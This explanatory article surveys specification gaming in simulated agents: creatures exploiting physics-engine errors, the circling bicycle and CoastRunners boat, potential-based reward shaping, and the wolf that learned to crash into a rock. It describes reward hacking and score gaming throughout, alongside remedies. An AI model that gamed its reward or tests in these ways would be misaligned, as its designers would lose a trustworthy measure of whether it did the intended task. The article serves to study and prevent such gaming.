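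Li and colleagues then subtracted reward for the share of the body within 5 cm of the ground, and divided the final fitness by that share. The robots that evolved had legs and lifted their bodies as they moved. With the original fitness function, rougher terrain also led to more complex bodies. Robots often adapted to potholes by evolving broad feet that pushed and pulled against the walls of the holes.

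The snakes did travel fast, so they were not gaming the score. Li and colleagues call them a local optimum, which assumes that some legged body would have been faster on flat ground, but they didn't demonstrate that. If no legged body would have been faster, the snakes were a valid solution and legs were an additional requirement.

Even a minor rule of the test can affect which bodies rank highest. Many simulators end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Qiu and colleagues trained controllers from scratch for each of their 100 bodies under three versions of this rule, then scored them all the same way. A strict version ended the episode when the torso fell below half its starting height, while another never ended an episode because of a fall. The correlation between the rankings under these two versions was only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Random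 variation between training runs alone would have left it at about 0.89.

Under the standard rule, training stopped when a body fell to a fifth of its starting height. Without that rule, bodies that had evolved on flat ground earned 45% less reward, while those that had evolved on rough ground earned 16% less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the flat-ground bodies had rarely had to recover from awkward positions as they evolved. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. This isn't gaming, because the flat-ground bodies could walk, but a designer who chose the best body under one rule would be choosing it partly for how well it suited that rule.

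Qiu and colleagues' main score also had a potential loophole. It averaged reward over only the steps before an episode ended, so a robot that lunged forward and fell could be scored on the lunge alone. When they repeated the comparison and counted every step after an early end as zero, the difference between the two groups of bodies remained.

Outright gaming still occurs when bodies and rewards change together. In *Debate2Create* (Qiu and Cygan, 2025), one language model proposes changes to a robot's body and another writes the reward for training its controller. Some robots learned to exploit the training reward by oscillating, and the second model then added penalties for moving backwards. To reduce this, Qiu and Cygan rank all candidates by a separate score based on distance from the starting point, so a generous reward formula alone can't improve a design's rank.

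Two rival methods in the comparison produced bodies that met the size limits but often could not stand, including a one-legged hopper with almost no thigh. These bodies scored close to zero, so they were search failures rather than specification gaming.

These papers don't show how often such exploits occur today. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, so a falling tower that someone noticed and fixed early would probably go unreported.

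## Creatures that move by exploiting errors in the physics simulator

Sims's falling towers moved sideways by toppling, as real towers would. But when he bred creatures for swimming and jumping, some moved in ways no real body could. They gained energy from errors in the program that computed their motion, and the extra speed or height counted toward their scores like any other.

### How a simulator adds energy

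A physics simulator advances in time steps, often a few thousandths or hundredths of a second long. In a typical step it adds up the forces on each body part, works out the accelerations and updates the velocities and positions. It also pushes apart any parts that overlap each other or the ground. Both the updating and the pushing can create energy from nothing.

The simplest way to update a position is the explicit Euler method, which assumes that the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step hold until its end. Take a body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. Its position is x, its velocity is v and its acceleration is −ω²x, where a larger ω means a faster swing. After one Euler step of length Δt,

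x′ = x + vΔt and v′ = v − ω²xΔt.

The energy of the swing, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). When we put in the new values, the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves

E′ = E (1 + (ωΔt)²).

The simulated swing gains energy at every step, whereas a real frictionless swing would keep its energy constant. The gain is 1% per step at ωΔt = 0.1 and 25% at ωΔt = 0.5. With 100 steps per second, those values of ωΔt correspond to about 1.6 and 8 swings per second.

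If water resistance removes 1% of the energy at each step, the slow swing's energy stays constant, but the fast swing still gains 24%. Such a simulator can therefore look fairly realistic for ordinary movements but be badly wrong for fast ones.

Collisions are the other main source of false energy. If the simulator checks for contact only at the end of each 10-millisecond step, a foot moving down at 3 m/s can be 3 cm inside the floor by the time of the check. Many simulators treat the overlap as a compressed spring and push the foot out with a force proportional to its depth. A real spring returns only the energy that went into compressing it, but the simulated foot entered the floor without slowing down, so the push adds up to ½kd² of energy, where k is the stiffness of the spring and d is the depth. Doubling the time step can double the depth, which quadruples the energy.

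Other simulators remove the whole overlap, d, within one step of length Δt. The body then leaves at a speed of about d/Δt, which is very high when the step is short.

### Twitching swimmers and colliding jumpers

According to a paper by Lehman, Sims and others, Sims's simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when body parts moved faster. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the energy added by these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

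Small parts suited this trick because a light part can reverse direction quickly. Sims also set each muscle's maximum strength according to the larger of the two blocks it joined, so a small flap on a big body could have a very strong muscle for its weight. The swinging weight is a simplified model of such a flap because it leaves out the muscles that drive the flap and the joint limits that restrain it. The model explains why fast twitching worked better than slow paddling, but it can't predict how fast the creatures swam.

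Sims's 1994 paper describes a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method and does not mention the Euler method. The Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method evaluates the forces several times per step, estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error is too large. The two accounts are compatible if Sims changed methods after seeing the twitchers, although neither says so directly. The change would have greatly reduced the simulator's errors. At ωΔt = 0.5, the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method changes the energy of a swinging weight by about 0.02% per step, compared with 25% for the Euler method.

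The jumpers exploited a fault in how the simulator handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues don't explain what the error was. In real physics, two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which can't lift the body's centre of mass. So the simulator must have applied unequal forces, or added energy that the creature then used to push off the ground.

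Both behaviours were specification gaming, because Sims wanted creatures that could swim and jump. After he patched the faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

### Soft robots that made the simulation coarser

Nick Cheney and co-workers evolved soft robots built from small cells, using a simulator that set its time step automatically. Shorter steps make a simulation take longer to run, so the program used a rule of thumb to set how long the steps could be. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and simulated them with shorter steps.

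Evolution could change the accuracy of the physics by changing the number of cells in the robots' bodies. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator's time steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground between checks. The simulator then pushed these cells out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

Cheney's team made three repairs, which Lehman and colleagues list:

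- They increased the damping on contact with the ground, so that less of the energy from each push survived.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot, which ruled out the bodies with the longest steps.
- They changed how the simulator calculated the time step, so that cells sank less deeply into the ground.

The third repair comes closest to addressing the cause. With damping alone, a robot could still sink and get pushed out, and might benefit from this if it found a more efficient way to vibrate. The size limit also excluded any small robot that would have moved legitimately.

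### Wall-walkers and a cartwheeling cheetah

Agents whose bodies don't evolve can also find such exploits. In the video game *NERO* (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), released in 2005, robot characters evolve their behaviour while a person plays. Players can place walls around the robots to teach them to get around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the vertical walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine the developers used. After the developers blocked this exploit, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

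A more recent case from Krakovna's list, as copied in *Specification Gaming Examples*, involves reinforcement learning. The Half-Cheetah is a flat, two-legged figure in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and its standard task is to run to the right as fast as possible. For *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used an existing algorithm that learns to predict the simulator and plans its actions with those predictions. They left the task unchanged but let a second program search for better settings of the algorithm, such as how quickly it learned and how far ahead it planned.

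Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel continuously, which was far faster than running. In one set of experiments, the best five agents averaged around 50,000 points over episodes of 1,000 steps. Since the reward was forward speed, that implies about 50 metres per second, or 180 km/h. In some runs, the agent moved so fast that numbers in the simulator overflowed and the program stopped with an error. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a plainer account of the same work, reproduces the warning of an unstable simulation and a "huge value" in an acceleration.

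The cartwheel was unexpected, but it is arguably a valid way to move fast. It may not have needed a bug to get started, because a real machine of this shape might also roll. However, its speed could grow without limit only because of a bug, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the Half-Cheetah environment.

One version of the tuning program returned agents to an earlier state when their performance dropped. Those agents never learned to cartwheel, and most scored around 10,000 by running. An agent had to stumble and fall before it could learn to roll, and this version discarded the ones that fell. The agents therefore stayed at a local optimum, running, which was the behaviour the task's designers had intended.

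Overflow ended the cheetah's run, so it brought no further reward, but it can also produce a perfect score. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Some applied a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, and the program calculated that the aircraft and pilot were under no stress. Lehman and colleagues report that almost perfect scores appeared suspiciously early.

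### What patches and limits can do

A patch is the cleanest remedy when someone knows where the fault is and can change the code. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. They had less freedom to patch faults with their commercial physics engine, which they ran in steps of 0.05 seconds. At that step length, a limb moving at 2 m/s travels 10 cm between updates.

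Some creatures evolved movements with forces and speeds that the physics engine could not handle. The engine's errors accumulated until the creature "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions. This happened even though Taylor and Massey had tried to limit the forces at the joints. Shorter time steps would have made the simulation more stable, but would have lengthened runs that already took four to eight hours.

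Taylor and Massey settled for monitoring the physics engine, which issued warnings when it was close to failing. They counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the test of any that exceeded a threshold. They also checked for impossibly high speeds and aborted the tests of creatures that had exploded. This method doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, but a creature can still pass if it gains a little false energy without triggering many warnings. They later tried other engines and found weaknesses in all of them, which they thought an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably encounter.

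Their creatures also gamed the score in ways that did not rely on errors in the physics engine. Some started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass and so counted as travel.

### Jakobi's noise

Patches, damping and monitors are meant to make the simulator more trustworthy. Jakobi (1997) wanted to evolve controllers in simulation that would work on real robots. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, he proposed leaving the simulator inaccurate but preventing the controllers from exploiting its inaccuracies.

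The designer first lists the interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Jakobi called these the base set. Everything else in the simulator is an implementation aspect, meaning an arbitrary detail with no counterpart in reality. The designer then varies each implementation aspect at random between trials and bases each controller's fitness on several trials. A controller that relies on such a detail will succeed in some trials and fail in others, so it should lose to a controller that ignores the detail. The designer also varies the base set, but only slightly, so that controllers can tolerate errors in how the simulator models it.

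The variation has to be between trials. In earlier experiments with Husbands and Harvey, Jakobi had added more noise than a real robot experiences, but it was present in every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise itself, so they scored well in simulation and failed badly on the robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side as the robot drove up the stem, and the robot had to turn towards that side at the junction. His simulator had about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. It modelled the walls as if they were part of an endless corridor, and treated the sensor readings at the junction as an implementation aspect. Controllers that reliably scored well in this crude simulation were also very robust on the real robot.

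The method has limits, some of which Jakobi pointed out. Implementation aspects can be hard to spot, because many are accidental by-products of writing the program. Too much variation prevents any successful controller from evolving. It also prevents evolution from using a real feature of the world that the designer left out of the base set.

Jakobi's method works only if the random versions of a detail have nothing in common that a controller can use. If a designer had varied the time step at random between trials, twitching would still have helped Sims's creatures in every trial, because explicit Euler adds energy to a swinging part at every step length. Switching at random to the implicit Euler method, which divides the energy of a swinging weight by 1 + (ωΔt)² instead of multiplying it, would have made twitching help in only some trials. But if twitching made a creature ten times faster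 in half of the trials, its average score could still beat that of a good swimmer. Scoring each creature on its worst trial would remove that advantage.

Robot researchers still use related methods. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes training policies for a humanoid robot with disturbances added to the forces at its joints. The disturbances stand in for physical effects that the simulator leaves out. The researchers trained the policies in one simulator, IsaacGym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, with softer ground, rough terrain and altered feet. The policies from every training run kept walking. Testing in a second simulator is also a good check for exploits, since a trick that depends on a bug in one simulator is unlikely to work in another.

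### Errors in current simulators

Modern physics engines still make large errors when objects touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) examined simulated tests in which robot arms handle household objects. In one episode, a policy placed a can correctly in a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single 4-millisecond step and the can flew out, so the test recorded a failure.

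Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a fixed threshold in PhysX, the engine that ran the test. Because of this threshold, PhysX registered an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and the basket's thin wall when they were not touching, then removed the whole overlap in one 4 ms step. Removing a typical false overlap of 21.5 mm in that time means a speed of 5.4 m/s.

On five tasks that involved placing objects in containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained an error of this kind. The policy had not learned to exploit the errors, which usually lowered its score. Scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, failed in the same way. But the errors are large enough to exploit, and training that rewarded a policy for throwing cans a long way would strongly favour behaviour that exploits them.

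To compare possible fixes, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in the basket with no robot present. PhysX threw it out from 91% of them, while MuJoCo, which by default removes overlaps gradually over several steps, threw it out from 5%. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates objects to 0.1 m/s stopped the throwing.

However, such a speed limit can disrupt legitimate contacts. When Zhou and colleagues kept one on throughout new episodes, the success rate rose on some tasks but fell from 87.5% to 50% on one. Correcting the threshold worked better. The policy then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and the error appeared in none of them.

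Some researchers now replace the physics engine with a neural network trained to predict a robot's motion, so the policy trains in a world that includes the network's mistakes. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested a published network of this kind for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. He trained policies inside 33 versions of the simulator, then ran the policies in an ordinary physics engine. Every version he had trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still.

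Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the original network. All of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained on 13 of them still failed. Training runs for 100 predicted steps at a time, so small errors can build up, and a policy earns more reward if it exploits them. A separate part of the network predicts whether the robot has fallen, but it was trained only on true states, never on the network's own predictions. A policy could therefore earn reward for movements that would topple the real robot.

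A policy's failure does not prove that it exploited an error in the simulator, because it may just have learned from wrong physics. Singh also tested only one robot, on flat ground, in a physics model he had built himself.

### Whether the objective or the world was wrong

One way to tell a flawed scoring formula from a flawed simulator is to consider how a behaviour would score under correct physics. Sims's towers would still score well, so the fault was in the formula. His twitching swimmers would lose their advantage because it came from errors in the simulator.

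Krakovna and colleagues define a task's specification more broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. They discuss a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They see the underlying problem as "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designer had assumed that the simulated body would behave like a real one, and the agent's way of moving worked only because that assumption was false.

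Krakovna and colleagues suggest that exploits can happen outside simulators too. Their example is a system that manages road traffic, whose designers assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. That assumption could be false, and a capable agent might find a flaw before the designers did.

The broader definition also fits *NERO* better. Walking up walls was wrong in that game because the designers intended walls to be obstacles, and neither the score nor the engine enforced that rule. Physical accuracy isn't the right test, since the game was not meant to predict how real robots move. The drawback is that the definition covers almost every case of specification gaming, because almost all of them involve a false assumption, such as the assumption that a fast creature must be walking. Calling the cause a failure of abstraction also doesn't help a designer decide whether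 to rewrite the scoring formula or repair the engine.

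## The bicycle and the racing boat that went round in circles

In 1998 an agent that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal learned to ride in circles. Jette Randløv, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, and Preben Alstrøm had rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but had not penalised it for moving away, so the flaw was in the reward, not the physics simulator. In 2016 a boat in a racing game also went in circles, to collect points that the game's designers had placed along the course. Both are cases of specification gaming. A theorem from 1999 shows how to repair the bicycle's reward, but the same repair does not work for the boat.

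### Balancing first, then riding to a goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a set place. Randløv describes the balancing task in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent had to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, in which time it covered 2.8 km. At each step it received the angle of the handlebars and the lean of the bicycle, and how fast each was changing. It then chose one of nine combinations of twisting the handlebars and shifting the rider's weight sideways. The reward was 0 at every step and −1 for a fall. A bicycle that circled without falling scored the same as one that rode straight, which was fair because the task was only to balance.

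For riding to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm used a different reward, shaped to guide the agent there, because an untrained agent would almost never reach the goal by chance. In the version of the task used in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2003), the goal is 1 km away, and a rider who does nothing falls over after 1.74 seconds on average, or about five metres.

At first, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for getting further away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the researchers' account of the result: the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

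Martin reports that Randløv and Alstrøm's algorithm took 1,700 episodes to learn to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. Under the resulting policies, the bicycle still tended to travel in circles that drifted towards the goal, so it covered about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away.

### What a lap earned

Suppose the agent receives a reward of c for each metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Riding in a circle of diameter D brings the bicycle D metres closer during part of each lap and takes it D metres further away during the rest, so every lap earns cD. The agent can keep collecting this reward for as long as it stays upright. Riding straight to a goal L metres away earns cL once, plus any reward for arriving.

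With c = 0.01, the bicycle earns a reward of 1 for each lap of a circle 100 m across, and 10 for riding the kilometre to the goal. Ten laps therefore earn as much as the whole trip, and take about 3.1 km of riding, or 19 minutes at the bicycle's speed of 2.8 m/s. After that, circling earns more unless there is a large bonus for reaching the goal. Smaller circles earn less per lap, but each lap is shorter in the same proportion, so the break-even distance is the same for circles of any size.

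This calculation leaves out discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step into the future. Randløv's balancing agent used γ = 0.99, and each simulator step lasted 0.01 seconds, so a reward ten seconds away counted for almost nothing. If the goal task used the same discount, even endless laps would have earned little discounted reward. Riding straight at the goal would have scored higher than circling because it earned reward at every step.

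In that case the circling was partly a local optimum. A bicycle that leans at a constant angle turns at a constant rate, so an agent that has barely learned to balance can easily end up circling. Under this reward, circling earned about a third as much per metre as riding straight. The reward was still faulty, since it gave credit for laps that brought the bicycle no nearer to the goal.

### Paying for changes in potential

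An obvious repair is to charge the agent as much for each metre lost as it earns for each metre gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result that explains why this kind of repair works. The designer first gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising that state is. For the bicycle, it could be −c times the distance to the goal. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent then receives, on top of its original reward, the shaping reward

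F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), which cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on down the line. This is called a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

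When γ = 1, the total shaping reward is the final potential minus the initial one. A closed loop ends in the state where it began, so its total is zero. The circling bicycle gains cD moving towards the goal and loses the same amount moving away.

The sum also explains the theorem about the best policy. If the potential is zero in the state that ends the episode, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so the policy that was best under the original reward remains the best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

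In a small example by Klassen, a row of states leads to a goal with a reward of 100, each move has a penalty of 1, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent can gain 1 per round trip by moving back and forth between two states, without ever reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step back also loses the 3 that the step forward added. A round trip then loses 2, as it did before any shaping.

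### The conditions of the theorem

The potential must be a function of the state, and the γ in the shaping formula must be the agent's discount factor. If there is no discounting, Klassen's statement of the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state after which no more reward is available. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites two later results. Grześ showed in 2017 that in episodes of finite length, every state that ends the episode must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) would favour some endings over others. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training.

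*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, every step of a loop can earn shaping reward, so it is too strong to summarise the theorem as saying that a loop earns none, as people sometimes do. For example, a bicycle that stands still 1,000 m from its goal, with γ = 0.99 and a potential of minus the distance, earns −990 + 1,000 = 10 at each step. Discounted and summed for ever, these rewards come to 1,000, which is also the total discounted shaping reward for riding to the goal. Standing still therefore brings no advantage in shaping reward, and the two behaviours differ only in the original reward for arriving.

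Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any shaping reward without the potential-based form, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. They traced two known failures to rewards of this kind, the bicycle and a soccer-playing agent. The soccer agent's designers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible, since each touch earned reward and losing contact carried no penalty. If the reward had been based on a potential that was higher when the agent had the ball, the agent would have lost at each separation what it gained at each touch.

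Under the converse, shaping that is not potential-based can still work on some tasks. Martin penalised the bicycle at each step for the square of its angle to the goal, plus ten times the square of its lean. This penalty is not potential-based, but it discourages circling, because a circling bicycle spends much of each lap pointing the wrong way. The agent fell 40 to 60 times before it rode without falling, and after one more episode it rode almost directly to the goal. Some of the reduction from 4,200 episodes came from a different algorithm and a simpler policy. When Martin drew policies of that simple type at random, up to 0.55% of them reached the goal consistently.

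### A sound reward can still teach slowly

In 2003 Lagoudakis and Parr trained a rider on Randløv and Alstrøm's simulator. Their shaping reward was 1% of the net change in the distance to the goal, in metres, so moving away reduced the reward by as much as moving the same distance closer increased it. A second shaping reward used the net change in the square of the bicycle's lean. With 5,000 short training episodes, their algorithm produced a successful policy about 95% of the time, and a rider following one usually travelled little more than 1 km to reach the goal.

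Lagoudakis and Parr then repeated the experiment with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The resulting agent never rode the bicycle to the goal, although after 100 passes over the same data it sometimes balanced for all 72,000 steps of a test. It had not finished learning, because reaching the goal would have scored higher.

The theorem covers only which policy is best at the end. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the task. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. An agent that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates of future reward already include the potential.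 The potential therefore works like a first guess at future reward, which saves time if it is good but which the agent has to unlearn if it is bad.

Even the rule about end states can mislead an agent early on. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works through a navigation task on a grid with lava, where falling in ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the largest possible distance. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to the required zero. Over a whole episode, death and success bring the same total shaping, so an agent that has learned the task will avoid the lava. An agent that has not yet found the reward for arriving sees only the 0.5. (Other rewards make an early end attractive even to a fully trained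 agent.)

Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in the end states would change the lava step from +0.5 to −0.5. The best policy would stay the same, but the last step into the goal would carry a shaping penalty of almost 0.9, which the reward for arriving would have to outweigh.

### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points for progress round it, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company trained a reinforcement learning agent on this score.

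The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It turned in a large circle there, without needing to finish the race, and timed its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

The agent scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI adds that its score was also higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way. OpenAI does not report in its post how many people played or whether they were trying to score points or win the race. If they were racing, the 20% compares players with different aims. The comparison with a completed course is better evidence that the score was a poor measure of racing, because even a perfect racer would have scored less than the circling boat.

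### Why the repair fails for the boat

Both agents went round in circles because each lap earned more reward than it lost. The two cases differ in what reward remains once the designer removes the faulty one. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to reach a goal and added the progress reward as guidance. They could replace it with a potential-based reward, and by the theorem, the best policy would then be the same as with only the reward for arriving without a fall.

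The boat's only reward was the game's score, and the best known policy under that score was to circle in the lagoon. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the original reward favours the wrong behaviour. If OpenAI had kept the score and added a potential that rose with progress along the course, the agent would have gained a little reward for each metre forward and lost it again for each metre back. It would still have hit three targets on each lap of the lagoon, so circling would have remained the best known policy.

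Krakovna and colleagues instead treat the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and that changed the best policy from racing to circling. That fits the game's apparent purpose, since the designers presumably placed the targets to draw players along the course. But if the targets are the shaping reward, there is no underlying reward for finishing, and removing the targets would leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

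OpenAI could have fixed the boat's behaviour with a new reward for finishing quickly, using the targets as guidance. Klassen describes a task from Ng and colleagues' paper that shows how. An agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the state records how many it has. The potential rises by a fixed amount with each new flag, and passing an old flag again adds nothing. If the boat's potential counted only first hits, the boat could earn a reward from each of the lagoon's three targets only once. It would also need a reason to finish the race, which only the new reward could provide.

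In the post, OpenAI suggests other approaches that avoid writing the reward by hand. An agent could imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could also judge the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many racing games and infer that finishing usually matters. OpenAI warns that this last method can generalise wrongly, for instance from games in which driving off the road carries little penalty to a setting where it is dangerous. OpenAI does not report retraining the boat with any of these methods.

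Whether the boat's behaviour was a failure depends on the purpose of the test. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers developing learning algorithms can count a loophole as a good result if they use the game only to see how high the algorithms can score. OpenAI's benchmark was meant to measure performance on racing games, so a high score from a boat that did not race was misleading.

### How current work writes progress rewards

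Robot bicycles now do stunts, and their progress rewards count movement away from the goal as well as towards it. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the change in distance to a goal point from one step to the next, with a weight of 200. Like Lagoudakis and Parr's reward, this leaves out the γ in Ng and colleagues' formula, so the theorem does not strictly apply. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the algebra for the difference. When the potential is minus the distance, leaving out γ is equivalent to adding a penalty for the remaining distance at every step to proper potential-based shaping. The penalty can change which policy is best, but it favours getting close to the goal sooner, and the agent still can't keep accumulating reward by riding in circles.

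Distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress when the right route leads away from it. *LineRides* (Rho, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) has a user draw a line through space for the bicycle to follow, and measures progress by the distance travelled along it. One of its five stunts is a three-point turn, in which the bicycle has to reverse partway through. A reward based on straight-line distance could penalise the reversing. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* deals with the same difficulty on a grid with walls by also considering a potential based on the number of steps along the shortest open path.

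Racing agents often earn reward for progress along a line that represents the track. On a closed circuit, this reward cannot come from a potential that depends on position alone, because a full lap ends where it began and would earn nothing. The state must also include the number of laps completed or the distance covered so far along the line. A boat would then earn reward for every lap of the course but nothing overall for circling in a lagoon.

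Some tasks don't need a reward for progress. *CycleRL* (2026) trains a controller to balance and steer a bicycle, with a constant reward for each step it keeps going and another for matching a commanded speed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can lead an agent to put off finishing. This is a risk in a race, but not when the task is to stay upright, because that task has no finish. The study finds one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone safer because an agent can't collect them twice, although they can still change which route it prefers.

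Other projects use an AI model to supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that interprets images to help estimate how close each state is to the goal, and the estimates can improve throughout training. If an estimate is wrong, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy stays the same.

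## The wolf that ran into a boulder instead of chasing sheep

Unlike the bicycle and the boat, which earned more reward the longer they circled, a simulated wolf that became famous on the Chinese web in March 2021 lost points every second. Its designers wanted it to eat as many sheep as possible, but after many rounds of training it ran into a rock and died. Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, mentioned the wolf that month in *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality* as a funny and slightly disturbing example of a misspecified system.

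A later ChinAI issue, *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, gives the scoring, drawing on an article from the Chinese outlet AI Era. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for each second without a catch. The designers first trained it for 20,000 iterations and found it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned that hitting a rock lost fewer points than chasing sheep and failing to catch them.

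ChinAI does not name the learning algorithm or give the time limit for a round. The time limit matters because it determines how good a wolf has to be at catching sheep before chasing is worthwhile.

### When a crash scores more than a chase

Suppose the wolf can hit a rock immediately, which scores −1 and ends the round. If it instead chases for T seconds and has a probability p of catching one sheep, it scores 10p − 0.1T on average. Chasing is better when

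10p − 0.1T > −1, or p > 0.01T − 0.1.

| Length of the chase | Total time penalty | Chance of a catch must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 0.1 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 0.2 |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 0.5 |
| 110 seconds | 11 | 1 |

In a chase of less than 10 seconds, crashing always scores worse than chasing, because the wolf loses less than one point even if it catches nothing. Beyond 110 seconds, crashing always scores better, even if the wolf is certain to catch a sheep at the end. If the time penalty drove the wolf to crash, its rounds must have lasted more than 10 seconds.

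The table makes crashing look slightly better than it is, because a successful wolf may not need the whole round and a crashing wolf needs time to reach a rock. If a 30-second round ends with the first catch and successful chases last 15 seconds on average, a wolf scores 8.5 points for a catch and −3 for a failure. If the nearest rock is five seconds away, a crash scores −1.5, and the break-even chance of a catch falls from 20% to 13%. More sheep would lower it further. But a beginner that catches a sheep in one round out of twenty would average −2.4 points by chasing, so it would still do better to crash.

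Whether the wolf gains by crashing depends on the time left in the round. A poor hunter may gain with 30 seconds left, but in the last 10 seconds it should keep chasing. If the wolf is going to crash, it should do so early, because it can't recover the points it has already lost.

### Why a crashing wolf stays a poor hunter

A wolf with a random policy wanders, sometimes hits a rock and rarely meets a sheep. In a 30-second round, it scores −1.3 if it hits a rock after three seconds, −2.5 if it hits one after 15 seconds, and −3 if it never hits anything. Catches are too rare to affect the average much, so the learning algorithm makes early crashes more likely, which is the right response to this scoring for a wolf with so little skill.

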